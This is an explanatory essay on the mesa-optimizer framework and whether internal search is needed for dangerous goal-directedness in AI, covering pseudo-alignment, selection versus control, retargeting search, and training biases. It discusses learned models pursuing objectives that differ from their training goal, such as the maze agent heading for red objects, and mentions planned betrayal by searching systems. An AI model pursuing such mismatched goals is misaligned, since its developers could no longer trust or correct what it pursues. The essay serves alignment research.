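# Does dangerous goal-directedness require internal search?

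## Why did the mesa-optimizer framework define optimizers by internal search?

A mesa-optimizer is a machine-learning model that is trained by one optimization process and runs another. It considers candidate actions or plans, scores them against an objective, and acts on the best. This matters for AI safety because the model's objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on. Since 2019, researchers have disagreed about how much of the danger depends on the search. A model might pursue a harmful goal just as well without comparing candidates, by following learned rules or by responding to feedback as a thermostat does.

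A model here is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers choose a criterion, called the base objective, and a training algorithm to set the parameters. The algorithm is typically gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the parameters, each meant to improve the model's score on the base objective. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from reward, the base objective is generally the total reward the model can expect to collect. Training produces a policy, a mapping from what the model observes to what it does. A policy for mazes might take in a picture of the maze and return "left" or "right".

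Training scores a policy's actions but doesn't specify how the network should choose them. Two networks could make the same moves in every training maze, one by planning a route and the other by keeping a wall on its right.

### The 2019 definition

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) wanted a vocabulary for the case where training produces a system that itself optimizes. They call a system an optimizer if it meets two conditions. It must be "internally searching through a search space", which might consist of outputs, plans, strategies or whole policies, and it must be looking for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system".

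Gradient descent and planning algorithms both meet these two conditions. Gradient descent, for example, searches through possible parameter settings for ones that score well. When gradient descent (the "base optimizer") produces a network that also meets the conditions, that network is called a mesa-optimizer. The prefix comes from a Greek word for "below" and was chosen as the opposite of "meta". The term refers to the whole network and does not imply a separate agent inside it. As an illustration, Hubinger and colleagues pointed to TreeQN, a game-playing system whose designers built a tree search into the network's calculations. They suggested that a sufficiently flexible network might learn something similar without having it built in.

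Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal mechanism, so behaviour alone cannot show whether it is one. The standard example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably but runs no search and represents no objective. The person who designed it did the optimizing. Similarly, training optimizes a typical image classifier for accuracy, but the classifier itself generally doesn't optimize anything.

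The bottle cap example came from the researcher Daniel Filan, who used it against a rival definition of optimization. As Filan recalled in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, that definition counts a system as optimizing for a goal if the goal is better achieved than it would be if the system did not exist or had been randomly scrambled. A bottle cap easily meets this definition, even though it isn't an optimizer. Filan later argued that the definition also excludes some real optimizers.

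### Base, mesa- and behavioural objectives

If a model does search, the objective it uses in its search is its mesa-objective. Developers write the base objective (or train another model to supply it), but they have no direct way to write the mesa-objective, which is whatever training happened to find that worked. Hubinger and colleagues put the relationship in two lines, on the simplifying assumption that the model finds the best possible policy by its own lights:

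$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, π for a policy and 𝔼 for an expected value. On the left, training picks the parameters whose policy scores best on the base objective. On the right, the model picks the policy that scores best on the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective does not appear on the left, so it affects training only through the behaviour it leads to. After training ends, the model's actions depend on the mesa-objective alone.

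The third objective, the behavioural objective, is the one a system appears to pursue when someone watches it. "Risks from Learned Optimization" describes it as the objective recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring rewards from behaviour. Arguably everything has a behavioural objective, but a bottle cap's is the useless one of behaving exactly as a bottle cap behaves. A mesa-optimizer's is more likely to be informative, since a system that keeps choosing actions by one criterion will tend to look as though it is steering the world toward some outcome.

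A system can also have an informative behavioural objective but no clear mesa-objective. In a 2021 interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger, the paper's first author, gave the example of OpenAI Five, a set of agents that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. Anyone watching would conclude that the agents were trying to win. Hubinger guessed that they contained many heuristics, which training had selected because they won games, and not much search, so they had no coherent internal objective.

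*Risks from Learned Optimization* illustrates mismatched objectives with a maze. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn identical rewards. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the agent might go to a blue door, in which case its objective has held up (robust alignment). It might instead go to a red object (pseudo-alignment), or reach neither. The paper's concern is the second outcome, because the agent is still good at getting through mazes but uses that skill to pursue the wrong objective. The paper calls the task of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective the inner alignment problem. Outer alignment is the task of getting the base objective to match what the developers want.

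More careful training data would not necessarily help. In another of their examples, pressing a button always lights a lamp after ten seconds, and the reward depends on the lamp. Anyone who studies the data can tell from the delay that the lamp is what matters. But training scores only the button pressing, so a model whose goal is to press the button and a model whose goal is to light the lamp get the same score, since both press the button as often as they can.

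### The case for looking inside

On AXRP, Filan asked why optimizers shouldn't be defined by behaviour, since behaviour does the harm. He argued that gradient descent mostly selects on behaviour and people can say little about the insides of networks, so it ought to be easier to predict that trained models will act like optimizers than to predict what they contain. Hubinger agreed about gradient descent, but replied that a model that searches and a model made of heuristics can produce the same results throughout training and then behave differently in a new environment. Which one a developer gets depends on the inductive bias of the training process, which is its tendency to favour some solutions, such as simpler ones, over others that score equally well. These biases act on a network's internals, so estimating whether they favour optimizers (the 2019 paper argued that they often would) requires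 knowing what an optimizer looks like from the inside.

That is a good reason to want some mechanistic definition, but a weaker reason to choose search as the mechanism, since one could also ask how simple a feedback controller or a set of heuristics is.

Mikulik, another of the paper's authors, offered a related defence in forum comments collected in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*. Describing any system as an agent with an objective is a simplification, and the description will break down somewhere. If the system really does make its decisions by evaluating X, an observer at least knows where to expect the breakdown, such as where the evaluation doesn't connect properly with the rest of the system or where the system's picture of its environment is wrong. An observer can't tell this from a purely behavioural description ("it acts as though it wants X"), because it doesn't explain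 why the description worked.

The drawback of this definition is that it is hard to apply. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" existed and that, with the tools of 2019, it would be hard to tell whether a given model was one. Asked on AXRP how often trained networks are mesa-optimizers, Hubinger said he had no idea, and guessed that most systems of the time were not. It can even be hard to tell whether an objective is "explicitly represented". Filan described a badly written maze program with a variable named for utility, set to the length of the path, and another named for maximizing, set to a function that minimizes. Someone who trusted the labels would think the program seeks long paths, but it finds the shortest one. Hubinger said its mesa-objective is the reverse of the labelled one. So an explicit objective may not have a readable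 label, and finding it requires understanding what the whole mechanism does.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" makes its largest concession in a footnote. The footnote says the ultimate worry is optimization towards "some coherent but unsafe objective", and it assumes that search gives a system enough structure for coherent objectives to be expected. It calls this assumption reasonable but says it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. If search is not sufficient, a model could search, perhaps within some small sub-task, without pushing the world in any consistent direction. The definition would also exclude a model that pushes very consistently without search, which could exist if search is not necessary.

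The mesa-optimizer framework's creators used internal search as a stand-in for coherence, and said so. Hubinger repeated the point in 2021, saying that mesa-optimizers do not necessarily cover every kind of model worth worrying about.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) addressed this gap. Demski, a friendly critic who had commented on drafts of the mesa-optimizer paper and helped come up with its bottle cap example, objected that people use "optimization" for two quite different things.

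He called the first one "selection". His main example is simulated annealing, a standard optimization algorithm that constructs a candidate, gets feedback on how good it is, and tries again. After many rounds, it outputs a single choice. It can try any candidate at any time, trying one does not make the others better or worse, and only the final output counts. Natural selection is another example. The internal search that the 2019 definition requires is selection inside a trained model.

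The second is control, and a typical example is a heat-seeking missile. The missile repeatedly reads its sensors and adjusts its course, but it flies only one path. It cannot try a trajectory and then go back to try another, and each correction changes which corrections are available next. An observer who calls the missile good at its job is comparing its flight with hypothetical ones, and nothing inside the missile has to represent the objective the observer uses to judge it.

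Demski then ranked some examples by how much they resemble agents. Bottle caps rank lowest, with no meaningful sensors and no way of acting. A thermostat corrects the temperature when its reading is off. Real thermostats store a target temperature, but one can imagine a more tangled device in which no single part holds the target. Plants are like very complex thermostats that manage complicated things in complicated surroundings. A guided missile may go further and use a simple world model to track its target, while working out its steering from a formula, though Demski wasn't sure how actual missiles do it. Such a missile has an objective defined within its world model, but it has no "goal" in the 2019 sense because it never compares options. A chess program ranks highest. It is a controller, because every move in a real game counts, but it chooses each move by examining a great many possible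 ones. It is the only one of these examples that qualifies as an optimizer under the paper's definition, but Demski thought that things start to look like agents somewhere lower in the ranking.

Excluding the bottle cap is uncontroversial, but requiring internal search also excludes the plant and the missile, along with any far more capable system that works as they do. Demski thought such a system might be severely misaligned, though it would not attempt the explicitly planned betrayals that a searching system could.

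Demski did not claim that his distinction between selection and control was the only correct one, and he kept finding exceptions when he tried to sharpen it. He considered defining selection as getting perfect feedback on each option, but gradient descent is selection and often gets imperfect feedback, while a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. He also considered defining selection as happening offline, where only the end result counts, and control as happening live, but natural selection seems to happen live. He ended "somewhat confused", and raised the possibility that the two words name two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

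Mikulik endorsed the post and liked that last suggestion best: speaking of a mesa-objective means viewing a model as a selector, while speaking of a behavioural objective means viewing it as a controller. Mikulik also gave a reason for the paper's choice to define optimizers by internal search. A selector given an input very unlike anything it has met will still pick an output that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working altogether. In the red-door maze, an agent that plans routes to red things would plan one in a strange new maze as well, while an agent running on habits might just walk into a wall. The second agent would be useless there, but it would not be competently pursuing the wrong goal.

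Mikulik had "fairly low confidence" in this argument and raised an objection himself, that a system could plausibly behave coherently across a very broad range of situations without doing any selection. A thermostat, for example, works in rooms it has never been in. Since behaviour is what causes damage, Mikulik would have preferred a purely behavioural distinction, but the paper's authors had not found one. A more practical motive was that a reinforcement learner always acts as a controller, taking actions one after another, so if the definition included controllers, it would be hard to say which learned agents are not optimizers. Demski, replying to Mikulik, agreed with low confidence that controllers without search seem more likely to stop behaving coherently in unfamiliar conditions, but added that if a coherent one did appear with the wrong behavioural objective, some version of the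 inner alignment problem would arise.

### Two claims under one name

The term "mesa-optimizer" combines two claims, and a person can hold either without the other. The first, which Mikulik later labeled "Mesa≠Base", is that a trained system's own goals will in general differ from the criterion that training used to select it. The second, which he labeled "Optimisers", is that such systems are well described as optimizers, which in the paper's sense means that they pursue their goals by search. Mikulik regarded the first claim as the main point of the work and was happy to drop the second. The first claim requires only that it makes sense to attribute goals to the system, on whatever account of goals one prefers.

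Evidence that an agent learned the wrong goal is easily mistaken for evidence that it also searches internally. An agent that walks past the blue door to a red object has shown that it learned the wrong goal. But it could have reached the object by comparing routes or by following a simple rule such as "turn towards red", and its behavior would look the same either way. Another researcher proposed an experiment of this type, in which an agent trained to open chests might learn to hoard keys instead. Mikulik thought it was a good demonstration of an inner alignment failure but warned that it would not automatically be an example of a mesa-optimizer.

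## What counts as internal search?

In theory, an agent that turns towards red is easy to distinguish from one that compares routes to red things. Most cases are less clear, and researchers arguing about whether trained networks search have sometimes realized partway through that they meant different things by "search".

### A narrow sense and a broad one

In August 2022, Ivan Vendrov argued in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that training is less likely to produce search than many people believe. By "search" he meant evaluating several candidates and returning the best one, which Demski calls selection. A process is more search-like the more candidates it considers.

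Two days later, John Wentworth (2022) gave a much broader definition in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*. A general-purpose search process takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The definition does not specify how the process finds the plan.

Wentworth thought that many people pictured search as "babble and prune": producing lots of candidate solutions, throwing out the bad ones and repeating. People rarely plan like that. Someone who needs groceries might notice that their calendar is full but stores are everywhere, so they look for a free hour first and pick a store later. Then they remember that frozen food has to go straight home, and move the trip to the end of the day, without ever listing complete shopping trips and scoring them.

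Both definitions cover A*, a standard method for finding routes. A* builds partial routes out from the starting point and repeatedly extends the one with the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance left. Vendrov counts it because it typically evaluates millions of candidates on realistic problems, and Wentworth counts it because it accepts any start and destination. Both also count gradient descent, though Vendrov would hesitate over a network that ran only five steps of it internally before acting, because whatever set up the starting point would have contributed most of the result.

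They disagree about Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations. Given x + y = 5 and x − y = 1, it subtracts the first equation from the second to get −2y = −4, so y is 2 and x is 3. It never tests a candidate value. Vendrov thought it "quite strange" to call this a search, and pointed out that Wentworth's description seems to include it. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on Wentworth's post, made the same objection about a related method, and wanted to reserve the word "search" for processes that evaluate proposals. For Sourbut, a single proposal could be enough if the process might have rejected it.

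A lookup table, which stores an answer for each input, considers no candidates and so fails the narrow test. Another commenter under Vendrov's post objected that it passes the broad one, as does every other way of solving a problem. Wentworth answered that the definition excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. That rules out any table small enough to build, but the exclusion depends on how many problems a method can handle, whereas the 2019 definition depends on the mechanism the method uses.

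A thermostat fails both tests. It doesn't compare options, and the only problems it accepts are target temperatures. But Rubi Hudson's *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) noted that one could describe a thermostat as searching over two options, "up" and "down". Hudson tried to write a definition covering everything people reasonably call search, and judged the result "useless" for finding search inside a network because it was far too broad.

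Definitions of search differ most over whether human problem solving counts. Wentworth treats it as the model of general-purpose search. Vendrov said that a person working on a problem evaluates perhaps a few dozen possibilities and otherwise relies on abstractions and analogies, which he called "not very search-like". They roughly agreed about what people do, so this part of the dispute was about the meaning of a word, as Vendrov told another commenter. The rest of the dispute was substantive. Wentworth's post also included arguments about training, which made Vendrov substantially more inclined to expect something like A* inside networks.

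"Internal search" better fits the narrow sense, because that sense is closer to the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Wentworth's sense is better called "retargetable search", because the key property of such a search is that it can be given a new goal.

### Four programs on a grid

Take a grid of five by five squares with a target in the middle. A program can move one square up, down, left or right, and a move into the edge does nothing. The corners are the farthest squares from the target, at four moves. Here are four programs that all travel from the bottom left corner to the target by the same path (right, right, up, up):

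1. The arrow table stores an arrow for each square. It looks up the square it is on and follows the arrow.
2. The step rule stores the target's column and row. If the target is in a different column, it steps sideways towards it. Otherwise it steps up or down towards it.
3. The one-step comparer also stores the target. It works out where each of the four moves would land, counts the columns and rows left to cross from there, and makes the move that leaves the fewest. From the corner, right and up both leave three and the other two leave four. It settles ties in favour of sideways moves.
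4. The tree looks four moves ahead. With four choices each time, that makes $4^4 = 256$ sequences. It traces all of them and picks the one that reaches the target soonest, with the same tie-break. From the corner only six of the 256 get there, one for each way of ordering two moves right and two moves up.

Anyone watching would see all four make the same trip. In the narrow sense of "search", the arrow table and the step rule don't search, the one-step comparer searches a little, and the tree clearly does.

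The programs divide differently when the target moves. The arrow table needs new arrows. The step rule needs only two new numbers to reach the new target from anywhere on the grid. The tree also needs only two new numbers, but it finds nothing if the new target is more than four moves away. None of these programs is general in Wentworth's sense, because they can only go to squares. Still, the step rule shows that a system can be given a new goal even if it never compares candidates.

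Suppose the target is back in the middle, the square to its left is blocked, and each program starts on the far side of the block. The step rule bumps into the block forever. So does the one-step comparer, because going around would mean first moving away from the target. The tree, if it includes the block, finds a way around in four moves (up, right, right, down). But someone could write that detour into an arrow table, so taking it doesn't prove that a program searched.

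In *Searching for Search*, Nicholas Kees and janus (2022) say that a process performs N bits of optimization when it picks one solution out of $2^N$ candidates, and they suggest asking where those bits come from. Picking one sequence out of 256 takes eight bits. The tree gets them by comparing sequences while it runs. The arrow table picks the same sequence, but whoever drew the arrows had already selected it. In a trained network, training could have done the selecting. *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* (2026) warns that people who see little computation in a system may underestimate how much went into shaping it.

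### Goal, prediction and comparison

The word "search" tends to combine three things that can occur separately. The first is a represented goal, meaning something inside the system that specifies the outcome it steers towards, such that changing it would change where the system steers. The second is predicting an action's consequences before taking it. The third is comparing several options by scoring them, then picking one by its score.

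| System | Represented goal | Prediction of consequences | Comparison of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow table | No | No | No |
| Step rule | Yes | No | No |
| Guided missile that steers by formula | Yes | Yes | No |
| Network that takes the highest of its outputs | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Only at the last step |
| One-step comparer | Yes | Yes | Yes, 4 |
| Tree | Yes | Yes | Yes, 256 |

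The missile is Demski's example of a system with a goal and a world model but no search. Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) describes a similar rocket, which doesn't calculate how bad it would be to miss in each direction.

Matthew Barnett's *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019) imagines a small network that has learned to walk to the nearest key. The network selects only at the end, when it takes the largest of its output numbers, though it looks like an agent weighing its options by how many keys they bring. If taking the largest output counted as search, nearly every network that chooses between actions would be searching.

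In the comments on Barnett's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave much the same list: an explicit search algorithm, an explicit world model and an explicit utility function (a function that scores outcomes). He thought readers of the mesa-optimizer paper usually came away worried about systems with all three. Like Mikulik, he wanted people to worry about any system whose goal differs from the base objective, however it works internally.

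Finding one ingredient of search in a network doesn't establish that the others are present, so it matters to keep them separate when interpreting evidence. A probe that seems to detect a represented goal, for example, might have found a step rule instead. Hudson reached a similar conclusion on practical grounds and proposed looking for the parts of search instead of the whole. Hudson listed ten parts, including generating, evaluating, comparing and eliminating options, and hoped these would be easier to define and therefore to find.

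The candidates might also not look like plans. Kees and janus point out that a chess player can search over threats, because any successful plan has to deal with them. They also note that someone arranging a long trip will probably need a flight wherever they are going. A researcher who looked inside a network only for complete sequences of moves would miss this kind of search.

### Retargeting the search

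If a network does contain a represented goal that drives a search, perhaps developers could simply change that goal. Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes this under the name "Just Retarget the Search". Developers would need very good interpretability tools, which are tools for working out what a network's internal calculations do. They would find the AI's own concept of whatever they want it to aim at, such as what its user intends, then find the search process and set that concept as its target. This would be much like overwriting the two target numbers in the grid programs.

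Wentworth argued that this would eliminate the inner alignment problem, since developers would set the objective directly. They would still have to choose the right target, and Wentworth didn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence. It also assumes that the AI has a retargetable search. Wentworth's fallback was that an AI without one might not be very dangerous. That is reassuring only if dangerous intelligence requires retargetable search, and much of the wider dispute is about whether it does.

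Shah, replying to Wentworth's post, thought the AI systems that matter probably wouldn't contain such a search. A model that can do $10^{15}$ calculations can't consider $10^{100}$ plans. It might consider ten, or a million, but then the result depends mostly on how it generates those plans, and a new target doesn't necessarily change that. For example, if a program only proposes routes to red doors, changing its target to blue doors will make it pick the least bad route to a red door.

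This puzzled Wentworth because it sounded as though Shah thought all search was brute force. A* relies on heuristics, and there are general ways to generate them. The best understood is relaxation, which means ignoring some of the constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using its solution as a guide to the full problem. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a decent hint about which passage to try first. The one-step comparer's count of columns and rows is a heuristic of this kind. Used alone, it leaves the program stuck behind the block. A* could use the same count and get around the block, because it keeps track of other routes it could try.

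Wentworth added that such heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance helps when searching for a path between any two points in the maze. Likewise, a person with little free time benefits from finding an open slot first, whether planning a meeting or a vacation. So a search could switch to a new goal and keep most of its heuristics.

Shah doubted this, and thought A* heuristics were very specific to both the setting and the goal. Another commenter on the same post gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that speeds up its search with specialized heuristics for winning. Neither those heuristics nor its table of solved endgames would help if the goal were instead to collect as many pawns as possible. Wentworth's claim seems right for distances in a maze and wrong for Stockfish. We would have to study trained networks to find out which of these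 their heuristics resemble, since the definition of search doesn't tell us.

After several rounds of discussion, Shah asked which of two architectures Wentworth had in mind. The first is a system that calls a search subroutine. It comes up with useful subgoals, turns each into a precise problem, passes the problem to the subroutine and carries out the resulting plan. The second is a system that is itself a search. It has a model of the world, a set of high-level actions and one goal function. For each input, it searches for the best plan and takes that plan's first step.

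Shah had been assuming a system that is a search, because only that kind seemed to be a mesa-optimizer. A system that calls a search has no obvious mesa-objective, since its search subroutine works on whatever problem it gets. But a system that is a search has only one goal, so Shah expected training to fill it with heuristics specific to that goal, which would be hard to retarget. In a system that calls a search, the major alignment work would be in the part that formulates the subgoals, and it wasn't clear how retargeting would help there.

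Wentworth meant roughly the system with a subroutine, but with much of the subgoal-setting inside the search. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a search might first look for a route to Sacramento by calling itself with that nearer destination. These recursive calls are part of why Wentworth expects search to be retargetable. Developers would replace only the target of the "outermost call", and the search would then generate subgoals for the new target.

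Shah accepted that a trained system could have this architecture and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. Shah also agreed that the objection about the amount of computing required didn't clearly apply. But Shah still thought that real systems would be more closely tuned to the domains they were trained on, and that search would play a minor role.

The system with a subroutine is a difficult case for the mesa-optimizer framework. It contains all three ingredients, and a researcher inspecting it would find real search, but the system as a whole might have no single goal.

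### Do people fit the definition?

Shah also asked whether someone who could read and edit an adult human's brain could retarget that person, and guessed not. Wentworth guessed yes, and cited someone called Benito, whose job had included building a prototype of an office, housing 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Wentworth argued that if people can take on goals this varied, something in them must be retargetable, but conceded that most people "operate out of cache" most of the time, and that a person with one target wired in would be quite unlike a normal human.

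People are an important test case because they are the standard example of a mesa-optimizer. Evolution selected them for passing on their genes, but they pursue other things. Barnett argued, however, that people clearly don't meet the 2019 definition. When the brain makes a decision, Barnett said, it usually considers three or four alternatives at most, so it relies mostly on heuristics. There is also little reason to think it compares even those few alternatives against an explicit objective.

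The small number of alternatives is a weak objection, since the definition sets no minimum and the one-step comparer searches even though it considers only four moves. The missing objective is a bigger problem. Wei Dai suggested that the objective might be encoded in the connections of some neural network in the brain, and asked why that shouldn't count. Barnett answered that "explicit" means one could easily extract the information, and predicted that extracting a coherent reward function from a human brain would be very difficult. Hubinger later gave a looser reading, under which even Filan's mislabelled maze program has a mesa-objective.

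Dai's main reply was a counterexample, suggesting that the September 11 attackers had surely searched through possible plans for ones that served an objective. Dai asked for an example of people who were highly dangerous without doing this. Barnett allowed that someone who lists their options in a spreadsheet and picks the cheapest is optimizing explicitly, and that terrorist organizations may deliberate in a similar way. But Barnett said the typical human action is more like walking around, looking for food or talking to someone.

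That may well be true of typical actions, but Barnett wanted to draw a conclusion about danger. If people are dangerous without being mesa-optimizers, Barnett argued, then harmful behaviour outside training doesn't require a mesa-optimizer. This argument works only if people are dangerous even when they aren't planning explicitly, and Barnett had no detailed example ready. Another commenter pointed out that people do sometimes optimize explicitly, for instance when trying to get out of debt, and used a story about prisoners planning an escape to argue that a part-time planner can be nearly as dangerous as a full-time one.

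So people probably do search, but in episodes, and for goals that change from one episode to the next. This makes them look more like Shah's system that calls a search than his system that is a search. Ngo describes a similar mixture. A chief executive keeps a company on course much as a rocket keeps to its path, while a student who hopes to become a chief executive is too far from the goal to steer towards it and has to choose between plans. Ngo suggests that the criteria for choosing come from another control process, in which people keep adjusting their lives to fit a self-image, such as "I'm a good person". If that is right, the outermost process in a person is a controller that uses search when it needs to, and retargeting a person would require changing their self-image.

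## Does training favour search or heuristics?

Evolution produced people, who search at least some of the time, and plants, which don't. Gradient descent could in principle produce either kind of system. It adjusts a network according to how well its behaviour scores, so it will produce search only if search scores better than heuristics, or if the training process has a bias that makes networks that search easier to find.

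### Paying for search out of a training budget

Hubinger and colleagues used a small mathematical model to argue that training favours search. In the model, reaching a given level of performance takes a minimum number of bits of optimization. As with the arrow table and the tree, those bits can come from training, which tunes the network's heuristics in advance, or from the network's own search while it runs.

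Some tasks don't require search. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, for example. Developers also tend to use far more computing power to train a network than to run it, which favours learning heuristics in advance over searching at run time. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a wide variety of situations could favour search instead, because a heuristic has to work in every situation the network might meet, while a search only has to find a good action for the current one.

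Suppose an environment contains N different situations, and each one requires a completely different policy. The model has three other quantities:

- P is the total number of bits that training can apply, which is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the number of bits that the network applies by searching, each time it meets a situation.
- f(x) is the number of bits that training must spend to produce a network capable of x bits of search.

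Producing the search leaves P − f(x) bits for tuning. Tuning for one situation is useless in the others, so training has to split those bits N ways. The network doesn't have to split its search, because it can aim all x bits at whichever situation it is in. The total for each situation is therefore

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

The model assumes that training settles on the x that maximises this total without f(x) exceeding P.

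The paper doesn't specify f. As an illustration, take f(x) = x², so that each extra bit of search uses more of training's bits than the last, and let P be 10,000. When the network already does x bits of search, adding one more uses about 2x bits of training, which could instead have given each situation 2x/N bits of tuning. Adding search is therefore worthwhile until 2x = N, so the best x is N/2, if P is large enough to reach it.

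| Situations (N) | Best x | Tuning per situation | Total per situation | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With a thousand situations, the best x would be 500, but that would take 250,000 bits. The budget limits x to 100, which leaves no bits for tuning. Search adds a quarter of one percent to the total when there are ten situations, and provides all of it when there are a thousand.

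This result depends above all on the assumption that every situation needs its own policy. If the thousand situations instead fall into ten families, and one policy works throughout each family, training has to split its tuning only ten ways, and the best x drops from 100 back to 5. If a single policy works everywhere, there is no split, the total becomes P − x² + x, and the best x is half a bit. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of this part of the paper, raised this problem using the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that did well on many tasks with the same policy of predicting text. The commenter thought that adding such tasks makes it more worthwhile to spend effort in training, the opposite of what the paper's model predicts.

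N should count the situations that have nothing useful in common, but nobody knows how to count those for a task like writing software. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that N is vague, since an environment can have the same broad features everywhere but completely random details.

The model also assumes that a search is equally hard to produce in every environment. The paper justifies this on the grounds that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same wherever it is used. Another commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* called this "blatantly false" for any realistic optimizer. Many problems that are intractable in general are easy when they have a particular structure, so an efficient search has to contain knowledge about its domain, which training has to supply. One of the paper's authors replied that environments probably differ more in how much optimization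 they need than in how hard it is to produce an optimizer, but the commenter had the opposite intuition.

The same commenter questioned whether a bit of search is worth as much as a bit of tuning. Search helps in a new situation only if the network can identify its options, predict what each would lead to and evaluate those outcomes. A network with a poor world model might choose badly even if it searches a lot.

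The choice of f(x) = x² also favours search, because it assigns almost no overhead to the first few bits. Suppose that any search at all needs an extra 2,000 bits to set up. With ten situations, the best searching network then gets 802.5 bits per situation, compared with 1,000 for the network with no search. With a hundred situations, the searching network is still ahead, but only by 105 bits to 100. Hubinger and colleagues said that their model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions". It gives a reason to expect more search as tasks become more varied, but it can't show how varied they must be for search to do better.

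### Short programs and fast programs

*Risks from Learned Optimization* also makes a compression argument, which doesn't depend on the environment being varied. Training is biased towards simple solutions, and a search can be a very compact way of storing a complicated policy, because the network only has to store how to find the policy.

The paper's example is a network that trains on one long, complicated maze. Suppose that a general route-finding program takes 5,000 bits to write down, while a list of the maze's left-or-right turns takes one bit per turn. The list is shorter than the program if the maze has 1,000 turns, but twenty times longer if the maze has 100,000. For the longer maze, a training process that selects for short programs might find a mesa-optimizer that can solve any maze, even though it trained on only one. Compression doesn't help a network that has to memorize random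 noise, because noise contains no pattern to exploit.

But programs that don't search can also be short. In a maze without loops, a program that always keeps a wall on its right will also reach the exit, though it will wander into some dead ends. That rule is probably shorter than any route-finding search. The compression argument gives a good reason to expect general rules rather than memorized turns, but it needs a further step to show that the general rule will be search.

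Vendrov replied that the argument relies on the wrong kind of simplicity. Its measure is program length, usually formalised as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that does the job. This measure ignores how long the program takes to run. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order, is probably about the shortest sorting program there is, but it needs an average of 3.6 million shuffles to sort ten items. Vendrov suggested that short programs seem natural to people because programmers' time usually costs more than computer time, so programmers write code that is short and easy to understand.

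Gradient descent works under a different constraint. The developers fix the size and shape of the network beforehand, and so how much computing is available for each answer. Vendrov imagined limits of 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Training adjusts the parameters to give the best approximate answers within those limits. Any computing the network uses to compare candidates is unavailable for better heuristics. Vendrov thought that gradient descent doesn't select for short programs nearly strongly enough to make up for this, so the result "might well be a diffuse bundle of heuristics".

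Wentworth gave a reason to think that training does select for short programs. If a policy needs only a thousand of a network's million parameters, the other 999,000 can take any value without changing what the network does. An enormous number of parameter settings therefore produce the same policy, which makes training more likely to find one of them.

Vendrov disagreed, arguing that large networks learn general rules because of weight decay, a common training technique that keeps pulling parameters towards zero. Weight decay favours networks with a small L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared parameters), which is different from favouring short programs. A network with one parameter equal to 10 and the rest zero has the same norm as a network with a hundred parameters equal to 1 and the rest zero, but the second could take much longer to describe. Vendrov also argued that if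 most parameters were free to vary, people should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of ten to a hundred. In 2022 they seemed to manage about a factor of two before performance fell sharply.

Another commenter on Wentworth's post, Lucius Bushnaq, thought a factor of two was a lot, since it would mean half the directions in which the parameters can move make no difference. These directions needn't line up with individual parameters, so a network could have a lot of freedom without having any parts that someone could delete. Bushnaq had some mathematics suggesting that a small norm and a short description might be roughly equivalent. Vendrov said this was "definitely a crux".

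The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has complained that discussions of this topic are often vague about what simplicity means and in what sense training selects for it. That criticism seems fair here, because evidence that neural networks favour simple solutions supports the compression argument only if search is simple in the same sense.

### Where Vendrov would expect search

Vendrov made an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. If there are no shortcuts to learn, a network loses little by using its computation for search, so even a weak bias towards short programs could be enough to make training favour search.

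In the comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, one person held that heuristics alone can reach any level of performance, and another replied with an extreme example, a game that starts with a random string of characters. On each turn, the player adds "A" or "B" to the end, and the game replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, the output of a standard scrambling function with no known pattern. The player wins if the string's first bit is 1 after ten turns. A program can try sequences of moves until it finds one that wins, but it's hard to see what a heuristic for this game could look like, since a good position looks just like a bad one. The first commenter conceded the point and restricted the claim to "realistic" tasks, without knowing how to define them.

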